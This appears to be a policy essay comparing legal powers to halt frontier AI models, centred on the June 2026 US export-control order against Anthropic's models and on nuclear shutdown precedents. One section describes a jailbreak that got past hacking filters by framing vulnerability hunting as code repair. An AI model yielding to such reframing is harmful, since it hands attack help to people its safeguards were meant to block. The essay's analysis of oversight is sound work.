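The European Union's AI Act already covers withdrawing a frontier model. Article 93 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive body, request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission has been able to enforce this since August 2026. Although the article calls this a request, a developer that refuses can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company earning $20 billion a year could be fined up to $600 million.

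The European trigger is much looser than either American one, since it has no death-toll threshold and doesn't require an incident. But the procedure doesn't look designed for emergencies. The Commission can first ask for documents, test the model and hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer, and it can accept binding promises instead of a withdrawal. The procedure has no equivalent of the provisional order. And because Article 93 deals with models on the market, it would be a poor tool for stopping a training run or a company's internal use of an unreleased model.

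The Commission falls somewhere between an insulated regulator and an elected executive. EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from national governments, and no national leader can dismiss one. But the Commission's president can require a member to resign, and the European Parliament can remove the whole Commission by a two-thirds vote. The Act also provides for a panel of independent scientists who can alert the Commission to a dangerous model, but as in the FRONTIER Act, the scientists do not decide what to do about it.

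China's national emergency plan, revised in 2025, lists AI safety among the risks officials should prepare for, alongside pandemics and cyberattacks. The plan coordinates the state's response to disasters but doesn't set out a detailed procedure for halting a model. China's 2023 rules on generative AI let regulators order a company to suspend its service if it has refused to correct a violation or the case is serious. Those rules cover services offered to the public in China and exempt research that hasn't reached the public. These legal limits may not matter much in practice, because the regulators and the ministries they would coordinate with all answer to the Communist Party leadership.

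### An alarm on a Friday evening

Suppose a licensed outside evaluator is examining a model that a very large American developer already sells to businesses. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, the evaluator's engineers find that the model will give working instructions for disabling a regional power grid by an unpublished method. An attack would cause about $10 billion in property damage. Nobody seems to have attempted one yet.

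The engineers repeat the test, and by 8 p.m. the evaluator concludes that this is an imminent catastrophic risk. Under the FRONTIER Act, the evaluator must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable, and by 8 p.m. on Monday at the latest. The deadline depends on when the evaluator reaches its conclusion, so a cautious evaluator could spend several more days testing first.

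The evaluator calls on Friday night. The Secretary phones the Under Secretary, decides there is no time to give the company notice, and writes down why. The order must name the model, describe the danger, set out the restrictions and state what would end them. If the department has a template ready, it might serve the order by 11 p.m., and the order takes effect when served. The order could be narrow, blocking questions about industrial control systems but leaving the model available for other uses.

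Under the Kill Switch Act, the Secretary of Homeland Security can't order anything on Friday night because the dangerous behavior has appeared only in a structured test. The Secretary could ask the company to act voluntarily, or start an investigation and subpoena its records. The bill requires the company to have the technical means to restrict the model within minutes, but nobody in the government could make the company use them.

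Under Anthropic's draft, Commerce Department lawyers would start writing a petition. Federal judges hear urgent requests at night and on weekends, so finding one needn't take long. The department would also have to make its own case, which is harder, and its engineers might need most of Saturday to reproduce the result. The company's lawyers could answer with experts who say the instructions wouldn't work on a real grid. If the judge found the question difficult, the model might still be running on Monday.

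If there is a 1% chance each day that an attacker will discover the method and use it, each day of delay adds roughly $100 million to the expected loss. An evaluator that used its full 72 hours would add about $300 million, and so would a court case that lasted until Monday night.

Now suppose someone does use the model to black out a city, at 3 a.m. on Sunday. If the FRONTIER Act order was in force and the company obeyed it, the attacker would have had to cause the blackout without the model. The Kill Switch Act would now let the Secretary act, but perhaps not immediately. Because the model followed a human attacker's instructions, the most relevant part of the definition is probably unintended conduct that causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Officials might spend the first hours of the blackout adding up the losses to see whether they met either threshold. If they issued an order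 at 9 a.m., the company would have until 9 a.m. on Tuesday to petition for reconsideration, and the Secretary would have up to five days from the petition to answer.

If the alarm was false, the order of preference changes. Suppose the instructions depend on equipment that the grid stopped using years ago. Under Anthropic's draft, the company could show this to the judge before anyone lost access, and correcting the mistake would take little more than a weekend of legal work. Under the FRONTIER Act, the model would already be restricted. If the company applied on Saturday to have the order lifted, the Secretary would have two weeks to answer. If it also asked for a hearing, a decision might take more than four weeks. A sensible Secretary would lift the order as soon as the engineers understood the mistake, but an embarrassed one could take most of that time, and no judge could intervene on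 the basis of the evidence.

The FRONTIER Act sets no deadline for the Secretary to decide on an evaluator's referral, and the evaluator can't appeal if the Secretary prefers to wait. The Under Secretary can order more tests but can't restrict the model, so it stays on during the wait unless the president intervenes. The president could tell the Secretary to act, or appoint someone who will, but the exclusivity clause would prevent the president from halting the model for the same reason under another law.

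## The June 2026 order against Anthropic's models

On Friday, June 12, 2026, about six weeks before either House bill appeared, the Trump administration's Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models. By that night, the company had switched them off for everyone. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes the order as the first time the US government explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

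Anthropic had released the two models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days earlier. They share one underlying model, which can find software weaknesses and turn them into working attacks better than all but the best human experts. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organizations for defensive work, under a program called Project Glasswing. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with filters meant to block requests for help with hacking. Anthropic had warned that Fable 5 "could be misused to cause serious damage" without its safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*).

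### From a phone call to a shutdown

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, raised the alarm. Its researchers found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, and told Anthropic. On Thursday, June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on a call about something else. According to Herrera and Nolan, the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was handling the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to banks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called senior officials that evening or the next morning.

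Accounts of that Friday differ. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early in the day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. A source at the company said the government phoned at 1 p.m., allowed 90 minutes to take both models down, and gave no details of the threat. They also disagree about whether anyone could reach Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. An official said the company had said Amodei was at a wellness retreat, while a source close to Anthropic denied there was a retreat and said executives were in touch within 15 minutes, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026).

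The accounts agree that Amodei did not withdraw the model. Bessent told him directly that this was a bad decision, according to a Politico report cited in Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Lutnick's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and users lost access by about 10 p.m.

The government went from Jassy's warning to a binding order in about a day, and Anthropic complied in less than five hours. This is good evidence that cabinet secretaries can act quickly, but weaker evidence that they act faster than a regulator would. The legal tool Lutnick used required no hearing and no other department's consent, so an independent commission with the same tool might have been just as quick.

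The government also had an earlier chance to object. Anthropic told officials several times that it planned to release Fable on June 9, and they raised no objection, according to Axios' source close to the company. Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) cites a person close to Anthropic who said the government had helped test Fable and approved its release. If so, officials could have held the model back before anyone depended on it, and the Friday rush happened partly because their own review had missed what Amazon found within days.

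### An export license for a chatbot

Lutnick used an is-informed letter, in which the Commerce Department tells one company that a named item now needs an export license. The letter takes effect immediately, and the department doesn't have to publish it. Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). This one required Anthropic to get a license before sending either model abroad or giving any foreign person access to it, including the company's own foreign staff.

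The letter relied on two legal provisions. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The other is a regulation that lets Commerce require a license when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for disobedience. The license requirement would last until Commerce revised or rescinded it, according to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

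One legal difficulty is that a rule about Chinese and Russian military intelligence doesn't obviously justify cutting off civilians in countries like Canada. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) grants that the models' reported hacking abilities give fears about foreign intelligence services a factual basis, but finds no precedent for using this rule against every foreign person.

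A more basic question is whether using a model over the internet counts as exporting it. When a customer in Toronto sends a question to Anthropic's computers and receives an answer, the model stays where it is. In opinions issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, Commerce told companies that remote use of software was not an export unless they also transferred the underlying technology or source code. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to bring foreign remote access under export controls, which would probably have been unnecessary if the law already covered it.

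The government could answer that access gradually transfers some of the technology, because a foreign developer can ask a model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the replies, a technique called distillation. Anthropic has often complained that Chinese companies do this. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* questions this argument, pointing out that Commerce's rules exempt the machine-readable form of a program when a company shares it with foreigners in the United States, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the original code from it. It considers IEEPA, the law behind many economic sanctions, an even weaker basis for the order.

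The law professor Alan Rozenshtein was more sympathetic to the government. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), he suggested that a model's answers could be controlled technology if they contained the information needed for a cyberattack. But Lutnick's letter named the models rather than any category of answers. Charlie Bullock of LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the order was "on very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published computer code as protected speech.

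No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on June 23 but dropped the case after access returned, according to its lawyers' notice, Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). Commerce could use the same legal theory again, and a company facing criminal penalties would probably comply before disputing the order, as Anthropic did.

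The order had some democratic standing, since Congress gave Commerce wide authority over exports and Lutnick signed the letter. But Congress had never voted on whether a secretary should be able to recall an AI model, and it was hard to tell who was in charge, which made it hard for voters to hold the right person responsible. Bessent took Jassy's call, Lutnick issued the order, and the presidential adviser David Sacks defended it on social media. On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls* (2026). They asked what tests the department had relied on, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and "who in the administration decides whether access can be restored".

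### Why Americans lost access too

Although Lutnick did not forbid Americans to use the models, they lost access because Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality as they logged in. Nationality mattered even inside the United States because export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner there as an export to that person's home country.

A passport check at login would not have solved the problem, because many people reach a model through another company's product. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) explains that the controls could apply whenever a customer's foreign employees used the models indirectly, such as through a coding tool that passes requests along automatically. Anthropic would have needed to know the nationality of its customers' employees. Because mistakes carried criminal penalties,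 switching the models off for everyone was the safe choice.

The order didn't match the danger very well, because officials feared a particular ability but export law let them sort people only by nationality and destination. On its face, the letter would have let an American criminal keep using Fable while a French hospital lost it. Rozenshtein pointed out that it also applied to some of the Anthropic researchers who might have been needed to fix the safeguards. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* concludes that the order probably covered foreigners because officials had no other legal tool at hand, not because they wanted to cut off Europe. A law written for AI could have let officials restrict hacking requests while leaving the model available for other uses.

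The halt was less disruptive than it could have been. Fable had been available for only three days, so few businesses can have come to rely on it, and Anthropic's older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, kept working. Still, Anthropic put the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. American allies lost a tool they were using for cyber defense, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Business customers also found that their contracts didn't fit the situation. Service agreements usually give credits for short outages and may allow termination after long ones, but Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) notes that the 18-day suspension fell between the two.

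### What the bypass could do

Amazon's researchers gave Fable code with known flaws. The model refused to search it for security problems but helped when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. A model has to find a flaw to repair it, so an attacker could in principle learn from the answers. This description comes from Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, as reported by Kahn (2026) in *‘Fix this code’*. In one case the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw.

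In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic argued that one narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a model, because by that standard no company could release a new one. It called the flaws minor and previously known, and said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also said that it had promised strong but not perfect safeguards, and that nobody had found a "universal" jailbreak that unlocked a wide range of hacking skills. It complained that the government had presented its evidence only verbally.

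Later tests supported the company's main point. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models found the same flaws, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Every model it tested, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one demonstrated exploit. Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a great deal of money at stake, but about 100 security professionals, some from competitors such as Google, signed an open letter that reached much the same conclusion.

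If they were right, the order was probably a false alarm, because an attacker who lost access to Fable could have got the same help from GPT-5.5 that evening.

The administration's defense deserves more credit than the security specialists gave it. Officials had to judge what the jailbreak might lead to, as well as what it had already produced. Only Fable's safeguards kept the public from the abilities of Mythos, which Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release, and someone had got past them within days. According to CyberScoop, the administration reasoned that if American researchers could do this, foreign adversaries could too. An official told Axios that other companies' models did not pose the same kind of threat because they did not reach the level of Mythos. Weaker models' success with the same flaws shows that Amazon's demonstration was fairly harmless, but it doesn't rule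 out that someone could have extended the technique to something worse.

The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic export limits tied to suspected Chinese access* (2026) relays a Semafor report that the White House acted partly because it suspected a China-linked group had used Mythos. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that unauthorized outsiders had already gained access to Mythos, a restricted model, in April using information from a data breach. An Anthropic spokesperson said the White House never mentioned Chinese access in its conversations about the Fable jailbreak. If that suspicion was an important reason for the order, the company had no chance to respond to it.

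A short halt could have been reasonable even if the full 18 days of controls on Fable were not. Suppose, using invented numbers, that on June 12 officials saw a 5% chance that someone could extend the technique to the full hacking abilities of Mythos, and that this would create a 1% chance each day of an attack costing $100 billion. Leaving Fable on would then have added $50 million a day to the expected loss, which would justify a halt costing $20 million a day. If a few days of tests had reduced the 5% to 0.5%, the expected loss would have fallen to $5 million a day and the halt should have ended.

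It is unclear who in the government did the technical work. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce bureau responsible for export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked whether his bureau had done that evaluation, Kessler said that was the job of CAISI, the department's AI testing center, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic says CAISI's researchers have tested both the original safeguards and the replacements, and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers had a high opinion of the safeguards that had worried Lutnick.

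This doesn't prove that Lutnick overrode the experts, because CAISI may have reached its view only after June 12. The National Security Agency (NSA), which also employs experts, had been pressing for emergency export controls since before Fable's release, according to a Washington Post report that Herrera and Nolan cite. It was worried about who was getting Mythos. Officials had approved Anthropic's list of 111 organizations to receive access, and Anthropic then added about 50 more. One of the additions was a South Korean telecommunications company that the administration suspected of having ties to China. News reports identified it as SK Telecom, which denied any ties. Anthropic cut off a telecommunications company when the government asked, but the episode damaged officials' trust in Anthropic. CAISI and the NSA may therefore have given different advice because CAISI was examining the filters,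 while the NSA was concerned about who had access.

A permanent procedure would have helped. The think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that CAISI and the NSA jointly collect reports of jailbreaks, reproduce them, test them on other companies' models and rate their severity. With such a team, officials might have known by Sunday that other models could do the same thing. The team could advise a cabinet secretary as easily as an independent commission, so its absence is better evidence that the government was unprepared than that someone else should hold the power.

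The June order is also only one case, so even if it was a false alarm, it can't show how often cabinet secretaries raise false alarms, or whether commissioners with protected jobs would have waited after hearing from Amazon. The commissioners might have been more afraid than Lutnick of missing a danger.

### The Pentagon dispute

Many people suspected the order was punishment for Anthropic's earlier refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude. According to Baker McKenzie's *Thought for the Week*, the company had asked for only two contract exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. When talks failed, the administration ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models, and the Pentagon labeled the company a supply-chain risk.

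The government had never applied that label to an American business before. The label barred the armed forces from using Anthropic's models, and defense contractors from using them in work for the Pentagon. Anthropic challenged the designation in court. Understanding AI's *The MAGA power struggle that could decide the fate of Anthropic* points out that by June the administration was taking dramatic legal action against the company for the second time in months.

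Some evidence points to hostility toward Anthropic. The day after the order, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated it online as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. Officials targeted only Anthropic, although other companies' models could do what Amazon had demonstrated. Perhaps most damagingly, a source familiar with the administration's thinking told Axios that Anthropic had made matters worse by consulting Moussouris, an outside reviewer whom officials regarded as a "radical Democrat", as Kahn recounts. Moussouris's politics had no bearing on whether the jailbreak was dangerous. Several Democrats in Congress also suspected a motive other than security, according to Digital Health Insights.

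There is also evidence that the order was not retaliation. The complaint came from Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, which had good financial reasons to keep quiet. Relations between the company and the government had improved since April, when they worked together on the first release of Mythos. Officials gave Anthropic the chance to avoid the order by fixing the flaw or withdrawing the model. Sacks wrote that the administration acted "reluctantly", valued Anthropic's technology and wanted Fable back once the company had patched it. He also wrote that anyone who linked the order to the earlier dispute was wrong. The administration lifted the controls after 18 days, which it probably would not have done if it had been set on revenge.

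Two weeks after the order, the government pressed OpenAI to restrict its new model, GPT-5.6. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took this as proof that the June order was part of a new policy for the whole industry rather than special treatment for Anthropic. It does weaken the case that the order was retaliation, but OpenAI received a request before release, whereas Anthropic received an order with criminal penalties after release. Accusations of singling out Anthropic would also have given the government a reason to restrict another company.

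Officials seem to have been genuinely alarmed, but they already distrusted Anthropic and so were probably less willing to accept its assurances than those of a company they liked. Nobody outside the administration can measure how much the distrust mattered. An insulated regulator would have had no Pentagon contract to argue about, so fewer people would have doubted its motives. But Lutnick could still have sent the same letter under export law without asking the regulator.

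### How the models came back

Anthropic sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend for talks, which had reached an impasse by Tuesday, June 16. According to press reports that Herrera and Nolan describe, officials wanted guardrails that nobody could bypass, which many AI security experts consider impossible with current methods.

Lutnick first eased the order on June 26, when he exempted a list of approved organizations from the license requirement for Mythos 5, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's own. The list covered more than 100 American companies and government agencies, according to *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (Albergotti and Smith, 2026). Lutnick kept the right to change it "at any time". Mythos returned before Fable even though it had fewer safeguards, which makes some sense if officials trusted known users more than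 filters. The exemption also suggests that nationality had never been the real concern, since foreigners at approved companies could now use Mythos while ordinary Americans could not use Fable.

The rest of the controls ended on June 30, and Fable came back the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. The filter also blocked harmless programming requests more often, roughly as Moussouris had predicted when she wrote that any fix would weaken the model for defenders.

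Lutnick's letter listed three commitments by Anthropic: to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. The company also promised to give officials early access to important new models, along with computing power to test them. Anthropic began working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google on a common scale for rating jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could use it, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's description of Amazon's technique is accurate, the technique would score very low on the first measure.

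A shared scale like this could prevent some future arguments, but Lutnick did not adopt one in his letter. Commerce may reimpose the controls if "circumstances change" or Anthropic breaks its commitments. Spencer Fane, whose lawyers represented Legion LegalTech, found no criteria for reimposing them and no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. The FRONTIER Act would at least require every halt order to state what would end it.

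Anthropic had little leverage to ask for more. Investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, and it was preparing to sell shares to the public. The possibility that the government could switch off its products at any time was a risk to that sale, according to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). The company's agreement to these terms is therefore weak evidence that it thought them fair. In its June 12 statement, it had asked for a power to block unsafe releases under a law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Amodei had called for a similar power, with protection against political favoritism, days before the order.

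### Voluntary review after June

Ten days before the order, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for classified tests and voluntary early access to new models. *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI* (Reddy, 2026) explains that developers could ask whether an unreleased model qualified for review. They could also work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model before the public. The executive order expressly ruled out mandatory licensing, and Just Security argues that Trump couldn't have required licenses without a statute authorizing them.

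The administration was influencing releases well before the framework was ready. On June 26, the day Mythos partly returned, OpenAI announced that it would at first offer GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to this to reach a wider release sooner, but said that government vetting of early users should not become the normal way to release a model. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) treats the two cases as proof that the voluntary program was really compulsory preapproval.

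Kessler came close to agreeing in July, when Rep. Ami Bera asked how the government could make the next developer come forward. He answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". A developer can refuse a review, but it has seen what happened to Anthropic. *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Enterprise AI World, 2026) quotes Lutnick's announcement that the government had worked to "analyze and approve" Fable, wording that sounds much more like a licensing decision than a voluntary partnership.

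There is a reasonable case for this kind of pressure, since holding a model back for a month disrupts far fewer people than recalling it, and officials can adjust an informal system quickly as models change. Kessler told the committee that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. But an informal system depends heavily on the people running it. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, complained that the government had not hired the experts it needed and was running an "opaque, almost vibes-based system", as quoted by PYMNTS. Mayer Brown suggests a middle course in which Commerce would publish the technical features that make a model worrying, so that every developer would know in advance whether its model needed a license.

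The administration reportedly finished its framework in early August and declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress. In October, Conner was still asking who was allowed to see the framework and whether it barred developers from sharing models with other governments. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before its release, so a ban on sharing would remove one of the few expert checks that don't depend on officials in Washington.

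## Speed: the record of nuclear shutdown orders

Lutnick issued his order about a day after Amazon's warning reached the White House. The best evidence on whether an expert commission could act as fast comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects American reactors and can order them to shut down. The president appoints its five members with the Senate's consent, and until 2025 their protection from dismissal looked fairly secure.

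In its two best-documented shutdown cases, the NRC took months to learn that anything was wrong. It then decided to act within about a week, and the reactors shut down within about two days.

### How an immediate order works

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 gives the NRC its power over reactor licenses, and the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 2.202 Orders* sets out the procedure. The NRC serves the plant's owner with an order describing a violation, "potentially hazardous conditions" or some other sufficient ground. Normally the owner can ask for a hearing before the order takes effect. But the NRC can make the order effective immediately if it finds, and explains why, that the violation was willful or that public health, safety or the public interest requires immediate effect.

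Senior staff can sign a shutdown order. Harold Denton, who ran the reactor office, signed the 1979 orders after the commissioners agreed to his plan. Victor Stello, the agency's top staff official, signed the 1987 order. A large reactor needs time to stop safely, so Denton (1979) gave the Surry plant in Virginia 48 hours to bring its working reactor to cold shutdown, which means the cooling water is below its normal boiling point.

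The owner can object only after the order takes effect. It has 20 days to file a sworn answer and can demand a hearing. It can also ask the hearing officer to cancel the immediate effect by arguing that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". The NRC's staff then have five days to reply and must show adequate evidence, the same test the FRONTIER Act would use. The hearing officer has no fixed deadline and cannot suspend the order in the meantime. Even if the owner wins, the reactor stays off until the commissioners have reviewed the ruling.

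This procedure favors speed about as much as a legal procedure can. It is hard on an owner who has done nothing wrong, particularly because the order has no expiry date, whereas a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act would lapse after at most 45 days.

### An arithmetic error in five reactors

In the fall of 1978, engineers at Stone & Webster, the firm that had designed the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania, were rechecking the plant's emergency cooling water pipes because the valves on them were heavier than planned. One pipe looked too weak to survive an earthquake. According to a chronology that the NRC (1979) sent to Congress, on October 2 the firm told the plant's manager of an error, and on October 25 the plant's owner telephoned the NRC.

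The NRC did not understand the problem until March 8. The plant's owner withdrew its first report as mistaken in November, then reported in December that it had fixed the one pipe that needed work. An NRC inspector kept calling the plant for more information, and by December 22 he and engineers at headquarters suspected a larger problem. His office mailed headquarters a memo on January 18, but two weeks later nobody had formally handed the case over. When the NRC finally asked for a computer run, Stone & Webster had a policy against giving out such data, so they arranged to review it together. The NRC's engineers went into that meeting expecting to find that someone had entered the wrong numbers.

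They found a mistake in the program itself. An earthquake shakes a pipe both sideways and up and down, and each motion puts a load on it. If the program calculated that, at one point on the pipe, the first motion caused a load of 4 units in one direction and the second a load of 3 in the opposite direction, it subtracted them and reported a load of 1. But shaking keeps reversing, so the two loads can also act in the same direction and total 7. Engineers normally add the sizes of the two loads or take the square root of the sum of their squares, which here gives 5.

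From then on, the NRC moved quickly. On March 9 it warned the owners of four other reactors designed with the same program and sent three staff members to Stone & Webster's offices in Boston. The firm used its computer only for the new calculations, which by March 12 had shown that some of Beaver Valley's pipes were overstressed. Denton signed the orders on March 13, and all five reactors were cold by 10:40 p.m. on March 15. It helped that Beaver Valley's owner had already stopped producing power and that one of Surry's two reactors was off for repairs.

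Witnesses for Stone & Webster told Congress that the NRC could have chosen a milder measure. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, gave answers that seem good: running the reactors at lower power would not have reduced the stress on the pipes, nobody could forecast an earthquake, and extra staff would not have made the plants stronger.

The decision was also easier than an AI regulator's would be. Denton told reporters that the agency was not allowed to consider the economic and social effects of its safety actions (Associated Press, *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down*, Fort Myers News-Press, 1979). The five plants could generate about 4,100 megawatts, and he expected customers to pay more for electricity while they were off. In terms of the cost rule, the NRC had to estimate *p* and *L* but not *C*. An official deciding whether to switch off a model that hospitals use would have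 to estimate all three, and would probably need longer.

### Three Mile Island and the committee problem

On March 28, less than two weeks later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost cooling water and partly melted. The reactor had shut down automatically within seconds, so the NRC never had to decide whether to halt it, only how to advise the plant and whether people nearby should leave, questions it faced hour by hour.

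The NRC did this badly. By law, each of its five commissioners had "equal responsibility and authority in all decisions and actions", and they could not delegate their emergency powers to one member. According to the White House's *Reorganization Plan for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1980), nobody accountable could speak for the agency if the president or a governor wanted advice. The plan also mentions contradictory instructions during the accident. The commission that President Carter appointed to investigate the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the NRC had reacted "in an atmosphere of uncertainty" and that its actions were "ill-defined", as quoted in Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*.

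Carter's remedy was to put one commissioner in charge. Under the White House's *Reorganization Plan No. 1 of 1980* (1980), the chairman alone declares an emergency at a licensed plant, issues the orders and advises the public. The chairman can delegate these powers to another commissioner or to staff, but must follow the full commission's policies and report to it afterwards. Since 2014, the U.S. Code's *Notification and reports by Chairman* (2014) has also required the chairman to notify the other commissioners and four congressional committees within a day of starting to use the powers, and then to report to the committees every week.

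This history supports Hamilton's view that a council is a poor way to run an emergency. It doesn't support giving the power to the president, because Carter put one person in charge while keeping the job within the commission. The seven-member AI commission that Aipolis proposes could do the same by voting on policy in normal times and leaving emergencies to its chair. However, the president picks the NRC's chairman and can give the post to another commissioner at any time, so Carter's plan gave the emergency powers to the member with the least secure position.

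### Asleep at Peach Bottom

On March 24, 1987, the NRC's regional office heard that operators at Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, had been sleeping in the control room. An investigator interviewed people through the weekend. In *OI and Region I Cooperation on Peach Bottom*, Stello (1987) gave those interviews much of the credit for the agency's quick response. Stello ordered a shutdown on March 31, a week after the tip. The company had 36 hours to turn off the one reactor still running.

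The sleeping had gone on for at least five months, according to the NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987), and shift supervisors either tolerated it or should have known about it. The NRC stations inspectors at working reactors, but the investigation began only after a tip. Regular access to a site evidently doesn't guarantee that an inspector will see what happens on the night shift.

One official had been able to start the halt, but ending it required a vote of the commissioners. They voted 3 to 0 to lift the order after two years, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping*.

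By the count in GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office, this was the only enforcement order to shut down a working plant in the NRC's first 28 years. (The count leaves out the 1979 orders, although they also closed working plants.)

### The order the NRC didn't send

In 2001 the NRC wrote a shutdown order for Davis-Besse, a plant on the Ohio shore of Lake Erie, and then dropped it.

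That spring, inspections at a South Carolina plant had found large cracks in the metal tubes that pass through the lid of the reactor vessel. If a crack ran far enough around a tube, the pressure in the vessel could shoot the tube out and let the cooling water escape. In August the NRC asked the owners of similar reactors to inspect their tubes by December 31 or explain why it was safe to wait. Inspecting the tubes required shutting down the reactor, and Davis-Besse's owner, FirstEnergy, wanted to wait until the plant's scheduled refueling at the end of March.

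GAO found that in mid-September the NRC's staff thought a delay would satisfy only one of the agency's five safety principles. They drafted a shutdown order, which went to the commissioners on November 21. About a week later FirstEnergy offered to shut down by February 16 and to take precautions until then, such as running the reactor seven degrees cooler. The agency accepted the offer, although one NRC official described the precautions as "window dressing".

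In March 2002, workers inspecting the lid found a hole the size of a pineapple. Boric acid in the cooling water had leaked from the cracked tubes and eaten through six inches of steel. Only a steel lining less than a third of an inch thick held back the pressurized water, and it had begun to bulge and crack. If the lining had burst and the backup systems had failed, the reactor core would probably have melted.

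The NRC's inspector general investigated and accused the agency of delaying the shutdown largely to spare FirstEnergy the cost of closing early, and of having come to impose an "unreasonably high burden of requiring absolute proof" before it would close a plant. The commissioners unanimously rejected both accusations. Their chairman, Meserve (2003), wrote in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* that the staff had agreed that seven more weeks posed no significant safety concern, and that the cracks turned out to be no worse than the staff had predicted. He thought it unfair to judge the decision by the hole, which nobody had known about.

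GAO found nothing in the NRC's records to confirm or refute the charge about money, partly because the agency had not documented the key meetings. GAO agreed with the inspector general that the NRC believed it needed direct evidence of a leak to order a shutdown, even though the only way to get that evidence was to shut the reactor down and inspect it.

Meserve's point about hindsight is fair, but the decision looks weak even without considering the hole. The NRC estimated a 1 in 50 chance per year that a cracked tube would cause a serious leak, and a 1 in 370 chance that such a leak would damage the core. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. The guidance the staff were using generally ruled out an increase of more than 1 in 100,000. For the seven-week delay alone, the NRC put the added risk at about 1 in 200,000, ten times the limit in its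 guidance for relaxing a plant's operating rules. (Scaling the annual figure to seven weeks gives a risk closer to 1 in 140,000.) Officials replied that the extra risk was temporary and that they had allowed more at other plants. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too uncertain to be of much use, and too low because it ignored corrosion.

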